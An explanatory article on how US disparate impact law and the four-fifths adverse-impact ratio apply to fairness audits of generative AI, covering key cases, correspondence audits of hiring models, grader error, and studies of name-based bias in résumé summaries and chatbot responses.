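# Applying disparate impact tests to audits of generative AI outputs

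## Disparate impact law and audits of generative models

Disparate impact is a doctrine of United States discrimination law. Under it, an employer can break the law by using a practice that is neutral on its face, such as a written test for all applicants, if the practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. A protected group is defined by a trait the law covers, such as race, sex or religion. The doctrine took shape in disputes over job tests in the 1960s and 1970s. Courts and federal agencies developed statistical methods for applying it, most of which compare how often members of different groups pass.

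Auditors, who may be academics, regulators, consultants or the company that built the system, now run the same comparisons on generative AI models, which produce text or images in response to an instruction. The comparisons assume that some people pass and others fail. That assumption fits some uses of these models well and others hardly at all, so it is unclear how much of the legal test used on hiring records also applies to generated text and images.

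Disparate treatment, the older counterpart of disparate impact, means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The Congressional Research Service (2025) distinguishes the two by motive in *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* An employer who throws away applications from women commits disparate treatment. An employer who requires a diploma from every applicant may still be liable for disparate impact if far fewer Black applicants hold one and the job does not require it. Discrimination claims under the US Constitution always require intent, so disparate impact liability exists only under particular statutes. The theory began in employment law, and courts and agencies later extended it to housing, lending and age discrimination.

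### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces, is the main federal statute on employment discrimination. Section 703(a) has two parts. The first forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone, or otherwise to discriminate, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The second forbids an employer to classify workers in any way that would "deprive or tend to deprive" a person of opportunities because of those traits. The Supreme Court based the disparate impact doctrine on the second part in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

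The case came from a Duke Power station in North Carolina. As Turner (2015) recounts in *When the Court Makes Title VII Law and Policy*, the company had kept Black employees in a single department, Labor, where the highest wage ($1.565 an hour) was below the lowest wage anywhere else in the plant ($1.705). In 1955 the company began to require a high school education for the better departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two commercial aptitude tests for new workers seeking jobs in those departments, with pass marks near the national median for high school graduates. White workers met these requirements more often than Black workers, who had gone to inferior segregated schools.

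The trial court dismissed the suit because the workers had not proved intentional discrimination, and the court of appeals also found no discriminatory intent behind the requirements. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, holding that Title VII also covers "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer may keep such a practice only if business necessity justifies it. Duke Power had no evidence that a diploma or a test score was related to performance in the plant's jobs.

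Commentators dispute whether Congress intended any of this. Turner regards *Griggs* as judge-made law and argues that Congress in 1964 meant to address only intentional discrimination. Bains, a civil rights lawyer writing for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition, argues that the phrase "tend to deprive" already pointed towards effects, and that the EEOC had issued guidance in 1966 and 1970 that tests must measure qualities relevant to the job. The dispute matters much less in practice for Title VII since Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute, but it still affects how generously judges read the doctrine.

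A second ambiguity in *Griggs* has lasted longer. In its guide for judges, the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, finds two theories in the opinion. Under the narrow theory, disparate impact is a way to detect hidden intent when direct proof is unavailable. Under the broad theory, the law targets exclusion itself, regardless of intent. The choice matters a good deal for software because the narrow theory applies to a model mainly through the people who built or chose it, while the broad theory applies directly to the model's results.

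*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) set out the steps of a disparate impact case. The plaintiff shows a disparity, the employer justifies the practice, and the plaintiff may then show that another selection method would serve the employer as well without a similar racial effect. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Court extended the theory from standardised tests to subjective decisions, such as a supervisor's judgment about whom to promote.

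*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) then made claims harder to win. At salmon canneries in Alaska, minority workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the line, and white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere. The Court held that this imbalance did not by itself prove disparate impact. The plaintiffs had to compare the minority share of the better jobs with the minority share of the labour market for those jobs, and they had to name the particular practice that caused the gap. The employer had only to produce some evidence of a justification, while the burden of persuading the judge stayed with the plaintiff. A plaintiff who proposed an alternative practice had to show that it was equally effective for the business.

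Congress responded to *Wards Cove* with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which records a finding that the decision had weakened civil rights protections. The Act added section 703(k) to Title VII, putting disparate impact in the statute for the first time. It restored the employer's full burden of proof by defining "demonstrates" to cover both production and persuasion. It also returned the law on alternative employment practices to its state on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. The Federal Judicial Center doubts that this changed much, since *Albemarle* had already placed the burden of showing an alternative on the plaintiff.

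One part of *Wards Cove* survived, the requirement that the plaintiff identify a particular practice. If the elements of the employer's decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", however, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could help plaintiffs challenge a neural network, whose internal steps are hard to separate. Section 703(k) is still in the statute, but *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes how the federal government has turned against disparate impact enforcement since 2025.

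### The three steps of a claim

A plaintiff today begins a disparate impact claim by identifying a practice and offering statistical evidence that it causes a disparity between groups. A sufficient first showing, called a prima facie case, obliges the employer to justify the practice. The proper comparison is with people who were qualified and available for the job, not the general population. Courts also consider whether the gap could be due to chance in a small sample. Bains gives the usual standard as a probability of less than 5 per cent that chance alone produced the gap.

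At the second step, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is, in the statute's words, "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". For a test, this usually means a validation study, which might show that people with higher scores later make fewer errors at work. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win at the third step by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same business need and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

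The Congressional Research Service illustrates the sequence with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. Applicants point out that the rule excludes far more women than men. The employer replies that workers have to reach the top shelves, and the applicants suggest step stools as an alternative.

Computer scientists often treat a failed statistical comparison as a finding of discrimination and a passed one as compliance. Legally, neither result is conclusive. Raghavan and Kim stress in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the statistics only open the inquiry, by shifting the burden to the employer. An audit that only reports a gap between groups has therefore covered just the first of the three steps in a disparate impact analysis.

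Under Title VII, business necessity is a defence to a disparate impact claim but not to a claim of intentional discrimination. A plaintiff who proves intent may also recover compensatory and punitive damages, which the Civil Rights Act of 1991 does not allow for disparate impact alone. It therefore matters which theory an audit result supports, and audits of language models do not always make this clear.

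### The Uniform Guidelines and the adverse-impact ratio

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, several federal agencies with overlapping powers gave employers different answers about which tests they could safely keep using. In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice jointly issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* to give employers a single answer. The Guidelines explain in considerable technical detail how to validate a test, but they require validation only when a selection procedure has an adverse impact. Because validation was slow and expensive, the definition of adverse impact mattered a great deal to employers.

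For that the agencies chose a simple fraction. A group's selection rate is the number of its members whom the employer selects, divided by the number who applied. The adverse-impact ratio compares two such rates:

adverse-impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the reference group

The other groups are compared with a reference group, which in the Guidelines is the group with the highest rate. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white applicants take a test, and that 67 of the Black applicants and 90 of the white applicants pass. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.67 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.74. This is below 0.8, which the agencies generally treat as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim, who give these percentages, stress that the threshold is a rule of thumb for enforcement and has never been the legal definition of discrimination.

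Title VII gives the EEOC no power to make binding substantive rules, so courts treat the Guidelines as an interpretation. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the Supreme Court has sometimes given them great deference and sometimes hardly any. They have influenced practice much more than their legal status suggests, because anyone can calculate the ratio from four numbers.

### Correspondence audits

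Selection rates for real applicants show that groups fare differently, but seldom show why. Applicants differ in schooling, experience and many other ways besides race or sex, so an employer can always attribute the gap to those differences. Economists address this problem with correspondence audits, in which a researcher sends employers fictitious applications that match in every relevant respect except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and counts the invitations each group receives. If applications with one set of names systematically receive more invitations, the names are the only remaining explanation for the gap.

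Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan provided the template for these audits in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under distinctively White names and some under distinctively Black ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which adapts the method to AI, reports that the White names drew about 50 per cent more callbacks, a gap of roughly 3.2 percentage points over the Black names' rate of 6.5 per cent. The gap is small in percentage points because employers rarely called anyone, but the adverse-impact ratio is about 0.67.

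Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, sending around 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They found a smaller gap in the same direction.

Audits of human employers are slow and awkward to run. The researcher has to invent plausible applicants, wait for replies, and avoid sending one firm two applications so similar that somebody notices. Auditing a language model avoids nearly all of these difficulties. Because a model can process each request separately, an auditor can submit the same résumé under two names and be sure that neither application affects the response to the other. Each reply takes seconds and costs little, so the auditor can repeat the test thousands of times. The auditor also controls everything the model receives, whereas a researcher cannot control whether a recruiter is tired, busy or about to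 fill the post.

### Prompts, sampling and temperature

A prompt is the text that a user or program gives a model, including instructions and any material to work on, such as a job advertisement and a résumé. The model generates its reply one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one. Sampling means picking at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

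Temperature controls how much chance affects the output. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from the probabilities as the model calculated them. Lower settings favour the most likely continuation more strongly, and at zero the software always picks it.

The temperature setting can change an audit's results. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "yes" for a résumé under one name and 0.60 under another. At a temperature of 1, many repetitions would reveal a gap of ten percentage points. At zero, the model would answer "yes" to both names every time, and the gap would disappear. If the probabilities were 0.52 and 0.48, the gap would be four points at a temperature of 1, but at zero the model would always accept one candidate and reject the other. Measured selection rates therefore depend on both the model and its settings, and an auditor who wants to know how an employer's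 system behaves should use the employer's settings.

Gao and colleagues chose zero. They took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and built matched candidate profiles for each, with the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. They prompted fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen. After dropping a few incomplete records, they had 24,024 Black-White pairs for each model. Only pairs in which the two candidates received different answers contribute to the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the candidate with the White name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black name did in 443. The difference is 510 of the 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

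None of the thirteen newer models showed that pattern. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from changes in post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text. That is plausible, but their design cannot test it, and it includes only one model from before 2024. They also used only one prompt, so the experiment cannot show how far the gaps depend on its wording. The experiment does show that nobody can assume, without checking, that a result for human employers or an old model holds for a new one.

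A more basic limit is that a correspondence audit cannot detect the effect of characteristics that differ between groups, because it holds them constant by design. Duke Power's diploma rule would have passed such an audit. Two applicants without diplomas, identical except for their names, would both have been rejected, so the measured gap would have been zero. The harm in *Griggs* arose because real Black and white applicants did not have identical records. Similarly, a model that ignores names may still mark people down for something that is more common in one group. Banks and colleagues give the example of a lending model that is not given applicants' race but learns to predict default from the shops, banks and neighbourhoods they use.

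A gap found by the audit looks more like disparate treatment than disparate impact, since only the name differs. But it doesn't fit disparate treatment well either, because that theory normally requires a motive. Banks and colleagues think the intent standard becomes unworkable when courts apply it to AI systems, which is one reason lawyers turn to disparate impact even for evidence from paired tests. The statistical tools can still describe the gap, but an auditor who reports a ratio from matched pairs should not present it as an estimate of what would happen to a real pool of applicants.

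### Three uses of a model

How well the legal test fits depends heavily on what people do with the output. Three uses cover most of the range.

In use (a), a model answers yes or no on an applicant. Gao and colleagues tested this set-up, which is the closest to a 1960s aptitude test. If the employer acts on the answer, the model is making an allocative decision, one that gives or denies somebody a job, a loan, a home or a similar good. An auditor can calculate the rate of yeses for each group and divide one group's rate by another's.

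In use (b), a model summarises a résumé for a human who decides. The summary is an open-ended output, meaning free text rather than a decision or score. It might mention a candidate's management experience when the résumé has one name on it and omit it when the name is changed, and a recruiter who read only the summary might then choose differently. *Watson* brought discretionary human judgments within disparate impact doctrine, so the recruiter's involvement does not take the process outside the law. But before counting outcomes, the auditor has to adopt an outcome measure, a rule that turns the summary into something countable, such as a grade for how favourable it is or the recruiter's eventual decision.

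In use (c), a chatbot or image generator produces output that nobody uses to make decisions about people, such as a picture of a surgeon or a short story about a nurse. An auditor can still count how many of the surgeons are women, but it is much less clear who the applicants are, what rate the results should match, or who would have to justify a difference.

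## What counts as a selection in generated text and images

To calculate a selection rate, an auditor needs a person being judged, an outcome that is plainly better for that person than the alternative, and a decision that produces that outcome. Hiring records normally contain all three. Generated text and images often lack at least one, and what the auditor substitutes for it can determine the audit's result.

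Use (a), in which a model answers yes or no on an applicant, meets every condition if the employer acts on the answer. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that if a language model screens résumés and directly decides who gets an interview, disparate impact doctrine applies to it as it would to any other screening tool. Many systems return a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then has to apply the employer's own cut-off, because two groups with similar average scores can clear a high cut-off at quite different rates.

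In use (b), a model summarises a résumé for a recruiter. The recruiter is judging a person and will later make a decision, but the summary itself contains no favourable result. A line about ten years of experience might impress one recruiter and make another think the candidate too senior. Zollo and colleagues conclude that discrimination law cannot apply directly to an output that does not resemble a decision. That is fair for the summary alone, but the recruiter's interviews produce ordinary selection rates, which a plaintiff can still challenge under *Watson*. The plaintiff's difficulty would be tracing a gap in those rates to the summaries, or persuading a court that the summaries cannot be separated from the recruiter's judgment.

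Use (c), a chatbot or image generator whose output feeds no decision, meets hardly any of the conditions. Nobody is judging the nurse in a short story, who is not a real person. The user who asked for the story is real, but it is unclear whether a female main character is better or worse for her than a male one, and nobody decides anything about her. Some requests come closer to a decision. A user may miss out on a job because a chatbot wrote her a weaker cover letter than it wrote for another user, though the employer who rejects her has nothing to do with the chatbot.

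Researchers distinguish allocative harm, such as the loss of a job, from representational harm, which comes from how someone depicts or describes a group. Disparate impact doctrine developed around allocative harm. One output can cause both. A summary of job applicants that calls the women "supportive" and the men "decisive" repeats a stereotype and may also keep some of the women from getting an interview.

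### When the group appears in the output

An auditor of a hiring test knows how many men and women applied and can calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who passed. An image generator asked for "a surgeon" has no applicants, and the person's sex appears only in the output. Suppose that 80 of 100 such pictures show men and 20 show women. These figures are shares of a single total, so neither is a selection rate. Dividing 20 by 80 therefore doesn't produce an adverse-impact ratio, although the result, 0.25, resembles a very low one.

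An auditor can calculate a real ratio of selection rates only by inventing a pool of candidates. Suppose the generator picks its 100 surgeons, 20 of them women, from 1,000 candidates. If half the candidates are women, the selection rates are 4 per cent for women and 16 per cent for men, and the ratio is still 0.25. If 300 are women, the ratio rises to about 0.58. If 200 are women, it is exactly 1. The pictures are the same in each case, so the ratio changes only because the assumed pool does. In *Wards Cove*, the pool came from the labour market for the better jobs, but generated pictures have no such market. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024), a legal analysis of generative AI that focuses on EU law, lists several conflicting benchmarks for a fair mix of people in images, and none of them is a pool of applicants.

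An auditor doesn't need an exact benchmark to recognise a very lopsided result. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2023 test by the *Washington Post*, which asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a person receiving social services. It produced only non-White people, most of them with darker skin, although 63 per cent of food stamp recipients in the United States were White. Any plausible benchmark would have included some White people. Hacker and colleagues point out that each picture in such a case may be unobjectionable on its own, and that the skew becomes visible only when somebody counts many of them.

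If the prompt names the group, each group has its own denominator and the auditor can calculate a rate for each. For example, in another of their case studies, Zollo and colleagues request the same number of photographs of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic women and compare how often each set contains sexual content. This gives the rate of pictures with sexual content for each group, but there is still no applicant or decision from which to calculate a selection rate.

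### Outcome measures for text

For text, the auditor has to choose an outcome measure. One option is to have people grade how favourable each output is. If the graders resemble the eventual readers, their grades should be fairly close to how those readers would judge the text. But grading is slow, and because people disagree, the auditor usually needs several graders for each text.

A second language model can grade the outputs using written instructions. This is cheap enough for hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and auditors of chatbots now rely on it heavily. Simpler software can measure a text's length, count particular words or score its sentiment (how positive the wording is). These measures are easy to repeat, but a recruiter may not care about any of them.

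A grader assigns a stereotype label to a pair of responses, one written for a woman and one for a man, by judging whether the difference between them fits a harmful stereotype. This produces one number for the two groups together, so there are no separate rates for women and men from which to calculate an adverse-impact ratio.

The remaining option is to pass the text to whoever makes the decision and count the decisions. This is the only measure here that yields a true selection rate, but it is the most expensive if the decision-makers are human recruiters, so researchers often simulate them with another model.

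### How grader errors distort the result

Any grader makes mistakes, and the mistakes do not simply add noise that a larger sample will average away. Let *p* be the true share of favourable texts in a group, *s* the share of favourable texts that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of unfavourable texts that it wrongly marks as favourable. Then:

measured rate = (*s* × *p*) + (*f* × (1 − *p*))

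Suppose that 60 per cent of the summaries for white applicants and 40 per cent of those for Black applicants are favourable. The true ratio is 0.67. A grader that recognises 80 per cent of the favourable summaries and wrongly marks 30 per cent of the others as favourable would record rates of 60 and 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.83. The grader's error rates are the same for both groups, but they raise the ratio from below the four-fifths threshold to just above it.

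Grading errors that differ between groups can create a gap where none exists. Suppose half the summaries in each group are favourable, and the grader wrongly passes 10 per cent of the unfavourable ones in both. If it correctly passes 90 per cent of the favourable summaries under white names but only 70 per cent under Black names, it will record favourable rates of 50 and 40 per cent, a ratio of 0.80. An auditor who saw only these figures would attribute the gap to the model that wrote the summaries.

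The auditor has to check the grader's accuracy separately for each group, since a single overall figure can hide differences between groups. Removing names before grading keeps them from affecting the grades, but pronouns or the name of a college may still reveal the group.

An audit report also has to state whether the grader is meant to predict recruiters' decisions or to judge whether the summaries are even-handed. A summary is favourable if it makes a good impression on some reader, and real recruiters may be biased. A grader that reproduces their bias is useful for predicting who will get interviews, but it does a poor job of judging whether the summaries themselves are even-handed.

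### The résumé-summary experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested whether a reassuring outcome measure could hide a gap in later decisions. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write 250 résumés for the job of social worker in the New York area. Each was based on a random set of characteristics, such as age, education, personality and hobbies, that excluded race, ethnicity and close substitutes such as religion. The researchers then made four versions of each résumé, identical except for a stereotypical White, Black, Asian or Hispanic name, for a total of 1,000.

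Five small open models that an employer could run itself summarised every résumé in two or three sentences. The models were Llama-2, Gemma-2, Mistral, Qwen-2 and Phi-3, each with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a text overlaps with a reference text. Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, wrote the reference summaries.

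All five models looked fair on this measure, with average scores for the four groups within 0.02 of one another. Llama-2 had the highest average score, so an employer might well have chosen it and claimed that no less discriminatory model was available.

The researchers then used Llama-3-70B as the hiring manager, to score each candidate from 1 to 10 based on the summary. A score of 9 or more counted as an interview. With Llama-2's summaries, the interview rate for White candidates was about 5 percentage points higher than for Black or Hispanic candidates with identical résumés. With Gemma-2's summaries, the largest gap between any two groups was under 2 points.

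The overlap score could miss this because ROUGE measures how closely a summary matches the reference, not how favourably it presents the candidate. In one example, Qwen-2 summarised the same résumé once for "John Harris" and once for "Diego Hernandez". Diego's summary had the better ROUGE score, 0.42 against 0.33, but John's was longer and more positive in tone, and it described him as compassionate, a word missing from Diego's. The simulated manager gave John an interview and rejected Diego.

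The simulated manager also saw the names, so it alone could have produced the gap. To test this, the researchers had Llama-2 summarise the résumés without names, then added the names before the manager read the summaries. The gap shrank from 5.2 points to 2, with interview rates of 38.4 per cent for the best-placed group and 36.4 per cent for the worst-placed. This suggests that most of the original gap came from the summaries, but that the manager may account for up to 2 points, as much as the whole gap for Gemma-2. A more direct check would keep the summaries written with names and remove the names before the manager read them.

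Zollo and colleagues then tried sentiment, length, and words suggesting emotional intelligence or reliability, which were better suited to the task. Gemma-2 did better than Llama-2 on all of these measures, and the models with larger interview gaps generally did worse. These results are encouraging, but they come from five models, and the researchers had already seen the gaps they hoped to detect. An auditor could not yet assume that the same measures would predict interviews for accountants.

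The experiment's main limit is that no human made any of the decisions. Zollo and colleagues say they did not intend to simulate hiring faithfully. A human recruiter could open the full résumé, would compare candidates with one another and would probably not apply a fixed cut-off of 9. The gap is also modest, at 13 résumés out of 250, and the manager model sampled its scores at a temperature of 1, so some candidates would have crossed the cut-off by chance. If the top interview rate was near the 38 per cent found in the name-blind check, a gap of 5.2 points gives a ratio of about 0.86, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The experiment still shows the narrower point that equal scores on a text measure do not guarantee equal decisions.

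### Later studies of generated hiring text

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test, and it examines written recommendations. The researchers completed each of 2,484 public résumés in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in names, honorifics and pronouns, in a clause about affiliations and languages, and in descriptive words that people tend to apply more to women or to men. For every version, five models, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short rationale.

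Gender differences varied across the three outputs of the same models. The average salary estimate was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The job lists leaned only slightly towards management for men. The rationales described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency (drive and independence), which an auditor might take for stereotyping by the model.

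But much of that difference came from the résumés. The researchers had put words such as "empathetic" into the female versions and "decisive" into the male ones, and the models largely repeated them. When the two versions used the same descriptive words and differed only in name, honorific and pronouns, the warmth and agency of the rationales rarely differed significantly. Three of four models still estimated higher salaries for men in the ordinary recruiter's role, and one of four did in the expert's.

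Keita and colleagues therefore add support for the general lesson of the Zollo experiment but do not replicate it. They did not pass the rationales to a decision-maker, so they cannot say whether a warmer rationale affects who gets an interview. They list two newer studies of résumé summaries, by Seshadri and colleagues (2025) and Nghiem and colleagues (2026), and cite the first as evidence that edits with no demographic meaning can change results. An auditor needs to know how much a summary varies after such an edit before attributing a change to a name.

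### Chatbot responses to named users

The main study of use (c) is *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It investigated whether ChatGPT responds differently to users according to their names. The researchers call this first-person fairness, to distinguish it from fairness towards third parties such as job applicants. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15 per cent of a user's chats. The researchers could take a real request, attach a different stored name and generate new responses.

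They applied this to 1.1 million English prompts, 66 common tasks and six OpenAI models, comparing male with female names and White names with Asian, Black and Hispanic ones. GPT-4o graded the responses, and there was no statistically significant difference in quality, such as accuracy or clarity, by gender or race. This result is the closest to an allocative concern, since worse help with a cover letter could disadvantage a user.

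The study's main measure was a stereotype label. GPT-4o saw a request and two responses without knowing which name had produced which. It then judged whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. The researchers subtracted one direction from the other:

net rate = share of pairs matching the stereotype − share of pairs matching its reverse

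The subtraction corrects for chance variation in responses. One real request was for projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes interpreted as education and sometimes as engineering. If each interpretation came up half the time for every user, the woman would get education and the man engineering in a quarter of random pairs, and the reverse would happen in another quarter. The net rate would be zero, as it should be when the name has no effect.

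Across random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 per cent for every model. It was higher in open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where the old GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2 per cent. The other models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred responses, and found rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterwards.

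An auditor should not put such labels into an adverse-impact ratio. In GPT-4o-mini's responses, reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes in the expected direction. A ratio of about 0.1 would suggest extreme discrimination, but the system's net rate was below one in a thousand. The ratio has no legal meaning because neither number is the share of a group that received anything.

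In an early version, the researchers told the grader, GPT-4o, which response had gone to which group, and it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often reported a harmful stereotype in the opposite direction. Hiding the groups reduced this problem. They then compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of crowd workers on a small sample of public prompts, using 50 pairs of responses for gender.

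| Comparison | Correlation with average human rating | Same direction as humans |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male names | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and White names | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and White names | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and White names | 0.34 | 41.8% |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Eloundou and colleagues note that the second column is harder to interpret because many pairs had ratings close to zero, where the direction means little. Still, the grader was good for gender and poor for Hispanic names. The study reports generally lower stereotype rates for race than for gender, but a grader that misses stereotypes people see can also produce low rates. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, reached a correlation of 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison, so the choice of grader may matter more for some groups than for others.

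The researchers also had GPT-4o look for consistent differences in style. It rated the response to the female name as having simpler language in 52.1 per cent of pairs, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. With so many prompts, that was statistically significant. But GPT-4o's ratings of simplicity correlated at only 0.48 with human ratings, and the researchers treat this part as a proof of concept.

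Like a correspondence audit, the study changed the name and kept the request the same, so it could not detect worse responses to topics or writing styles that are more common in one group. It used only the first message of each chat and could not observe what users did with the responses.

OpenAI still runs a version of this test. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which covers the model's safety testing, describes more than 600 prompts that come after the user gives a name. The test compares only male and female names, and the older GPT-4o is still the grader. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini and divides the result by ten to estimate the difference in normal use. That correction assumes that bias falls by the same factor for every model on ordinary prompts, which may not hold for a new model.

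*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) presents CAB, a more public benchmark with a similar limit. CAB is a set of human-checked questions for comparing chatbots' responses across sex, race and religion. It includes only questions that scored high for bias, so it can help rank models, but its rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet a stereotype.

### Which outputs discrimination law reaches

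Title VII covers how employers treat applicants and employees. It can apply to a biased summary of an applicant if the summary affects who gets an interview, but it does not apply to a story written for a member of the public, because no employment opportunity depends on the story. The US housing and lending statutes are similarly limited to their own subjects.

European law has a wider range of relevant concepts. Indirect discrimination, its nearest equivalent to disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Hacker and colleagues use "generative discrimination" for the ways generated content can harm protected groups, and they sort such content by how well existing law fits it. Content that leads to a rejection or another disadvantageous decision fits the ordinary rules. Content that demeans people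 may be harassment. The hard cases are unbalanced representation, harmful stereotypes and misclassification, such as when software labels Black people as gorillas.

European courts have sometimes found discrimination even when no one was rejected. In *Feryn* (2008), a company director said publicly that his firm would not hire "immigrants". The Court of Justice of the European Union treated the statement as direct discrimination, partly because it would deter people from applying. Hacker and colleagues asked whether the same reasoning could cover a chatbot that says employers should not hire gay people. They concluded that it usually could not, because the statement must relate to an actual recruitment policy and have a decisive influence on hiring, and a general chatbot's output seldom does either.

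They also considered treating the whole AI system as a neutral practice, much as a nightclub's use of bouncers is neutral even if some bouncers discriminate. A court could then examine the system's overall effect. But the claimant would still have to show a disadvantage of a kind the law recognises, so the missing selection would still be a problem.

Harassment avoids that problem because it requires no decision, only unwanted conduct, related to a protected trait, that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment. A German court once found that xenophobic graffiti in a workplace toilet did not create such an environment because it covered only a small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues distinguish chatbots from that case because conversation is the core of what a chatbot offers. They propose that courts presume that a chatbot which demeans one user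 will demean others, unless the company proves otherwise. This argument is reasonable for slurs but helps little with the hundred pictures of surgeons. Hacker and colleagues accept that unbalanced images will seldom amount to harassment and that their effect on hiring would be hard to prove.

### Should the law cover outputs that allocate nothing?

The argument for extending the law begins with the harm that stigma and stereotyping can do to a group even if nobody loses a job. This harm may build up over many outputs that look harmless one at a time, and an individual user cannot see the pattern. Hacker and colleagues consider the existing categories inadequate for such cases and call for legal changes that include mandatory testing and auditing. A doctrine concerned with effects is appealing here because the harm exists only in the aggregate.

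A further, practical point in favour is that, as *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes, users can test and contest generated content and developers can adjust their models in response. A newspaper archive or a film industry may contain the same stereotypes, but nobody can correct them with an update.

The case against applying disparate impact tests to generated text and images is stronger than the case against regulating them in general. Without applicants, a court would have to decide the proper mix of people in a picture before it could find a disparity. It would then have to ask whether the practice was necessary for the business, and it is hard to see what that would mean for a short story. A rule against imbalance could also reward inaccuracy. In 2024 Google's Gemini generated racially diverse pictures of Nazi soldiers and the American Founding Fathers, which Hacker and colleagues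 use to show how corrections can conflict with history. *The Ethics of Generative AI* separates objectionable bias from legitimate cultural specificity and creative variation, a distinction that a ratio cannot capture.

In the United States, free speech is a further obstacle. Hacker and colleagues note that American law gives speech, including commercial speech, much more weight than European law does. Alice Xiang's essay *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI* (2024) treats the protection of people from representational harms as an open legal question.

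A more modest approach would require companies to measure fairness and publish the results. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends this over enforcing particular fairness outcomes, partly because researchers still understand little about how development decisions affect fairness in use. This approach seems to suit use (c) better. A company could report its stereotype rates, the grader it used and how well that grader agrees with people from each group, without treating a story as having selected or rejected anyone.

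However, whether an image counts as a selection can depend on how it is used. An employer that fills its job advertisements with generated pictures of white men may discourage other people from applying, which is the kind of effect that concerned the court in *Feryn*. An auditor could test for this effect by running the advertisement with different pictures and counting who applies.

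## The adverse-impact ratio and the four-fifths threshold

An auditor can divide one group's selection rate by another's and check whether the result is below 0.8. In the 1978 Guidelines, this check is one sentence in a paragraph of mostly exceptions. Software developers later adopted the check without the exceptions. It is now used in audits of language models, where it can miss large differences in rare harms.

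### The rule and its exceptions

The EEOC (1978) and its partner agencies set the threshold in section 4D of the Guidelines. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, that rate will "generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse ...". The agencies will generally not treat a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. Section 4D describes how the agencies expect to act, and the word "generally" leaves them room to make exceptions.

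A gap in selection rates that is too small to fail the four-fifths test can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it and that it is large enough to matter. It can also count if the employer discouraged one group from applying, because selection rates leave out people who never apply. A gap large enough to fail the test may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive produced an unusual pool of minority or female candidates.

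When an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at how the same procedure performed elsewhere. This evidence could help in audits of language models, since many employers may use the same model. But the Guidelines require that the other employers used the procedure in the same manner, and two firms that use different prompts are arguably not doing so.

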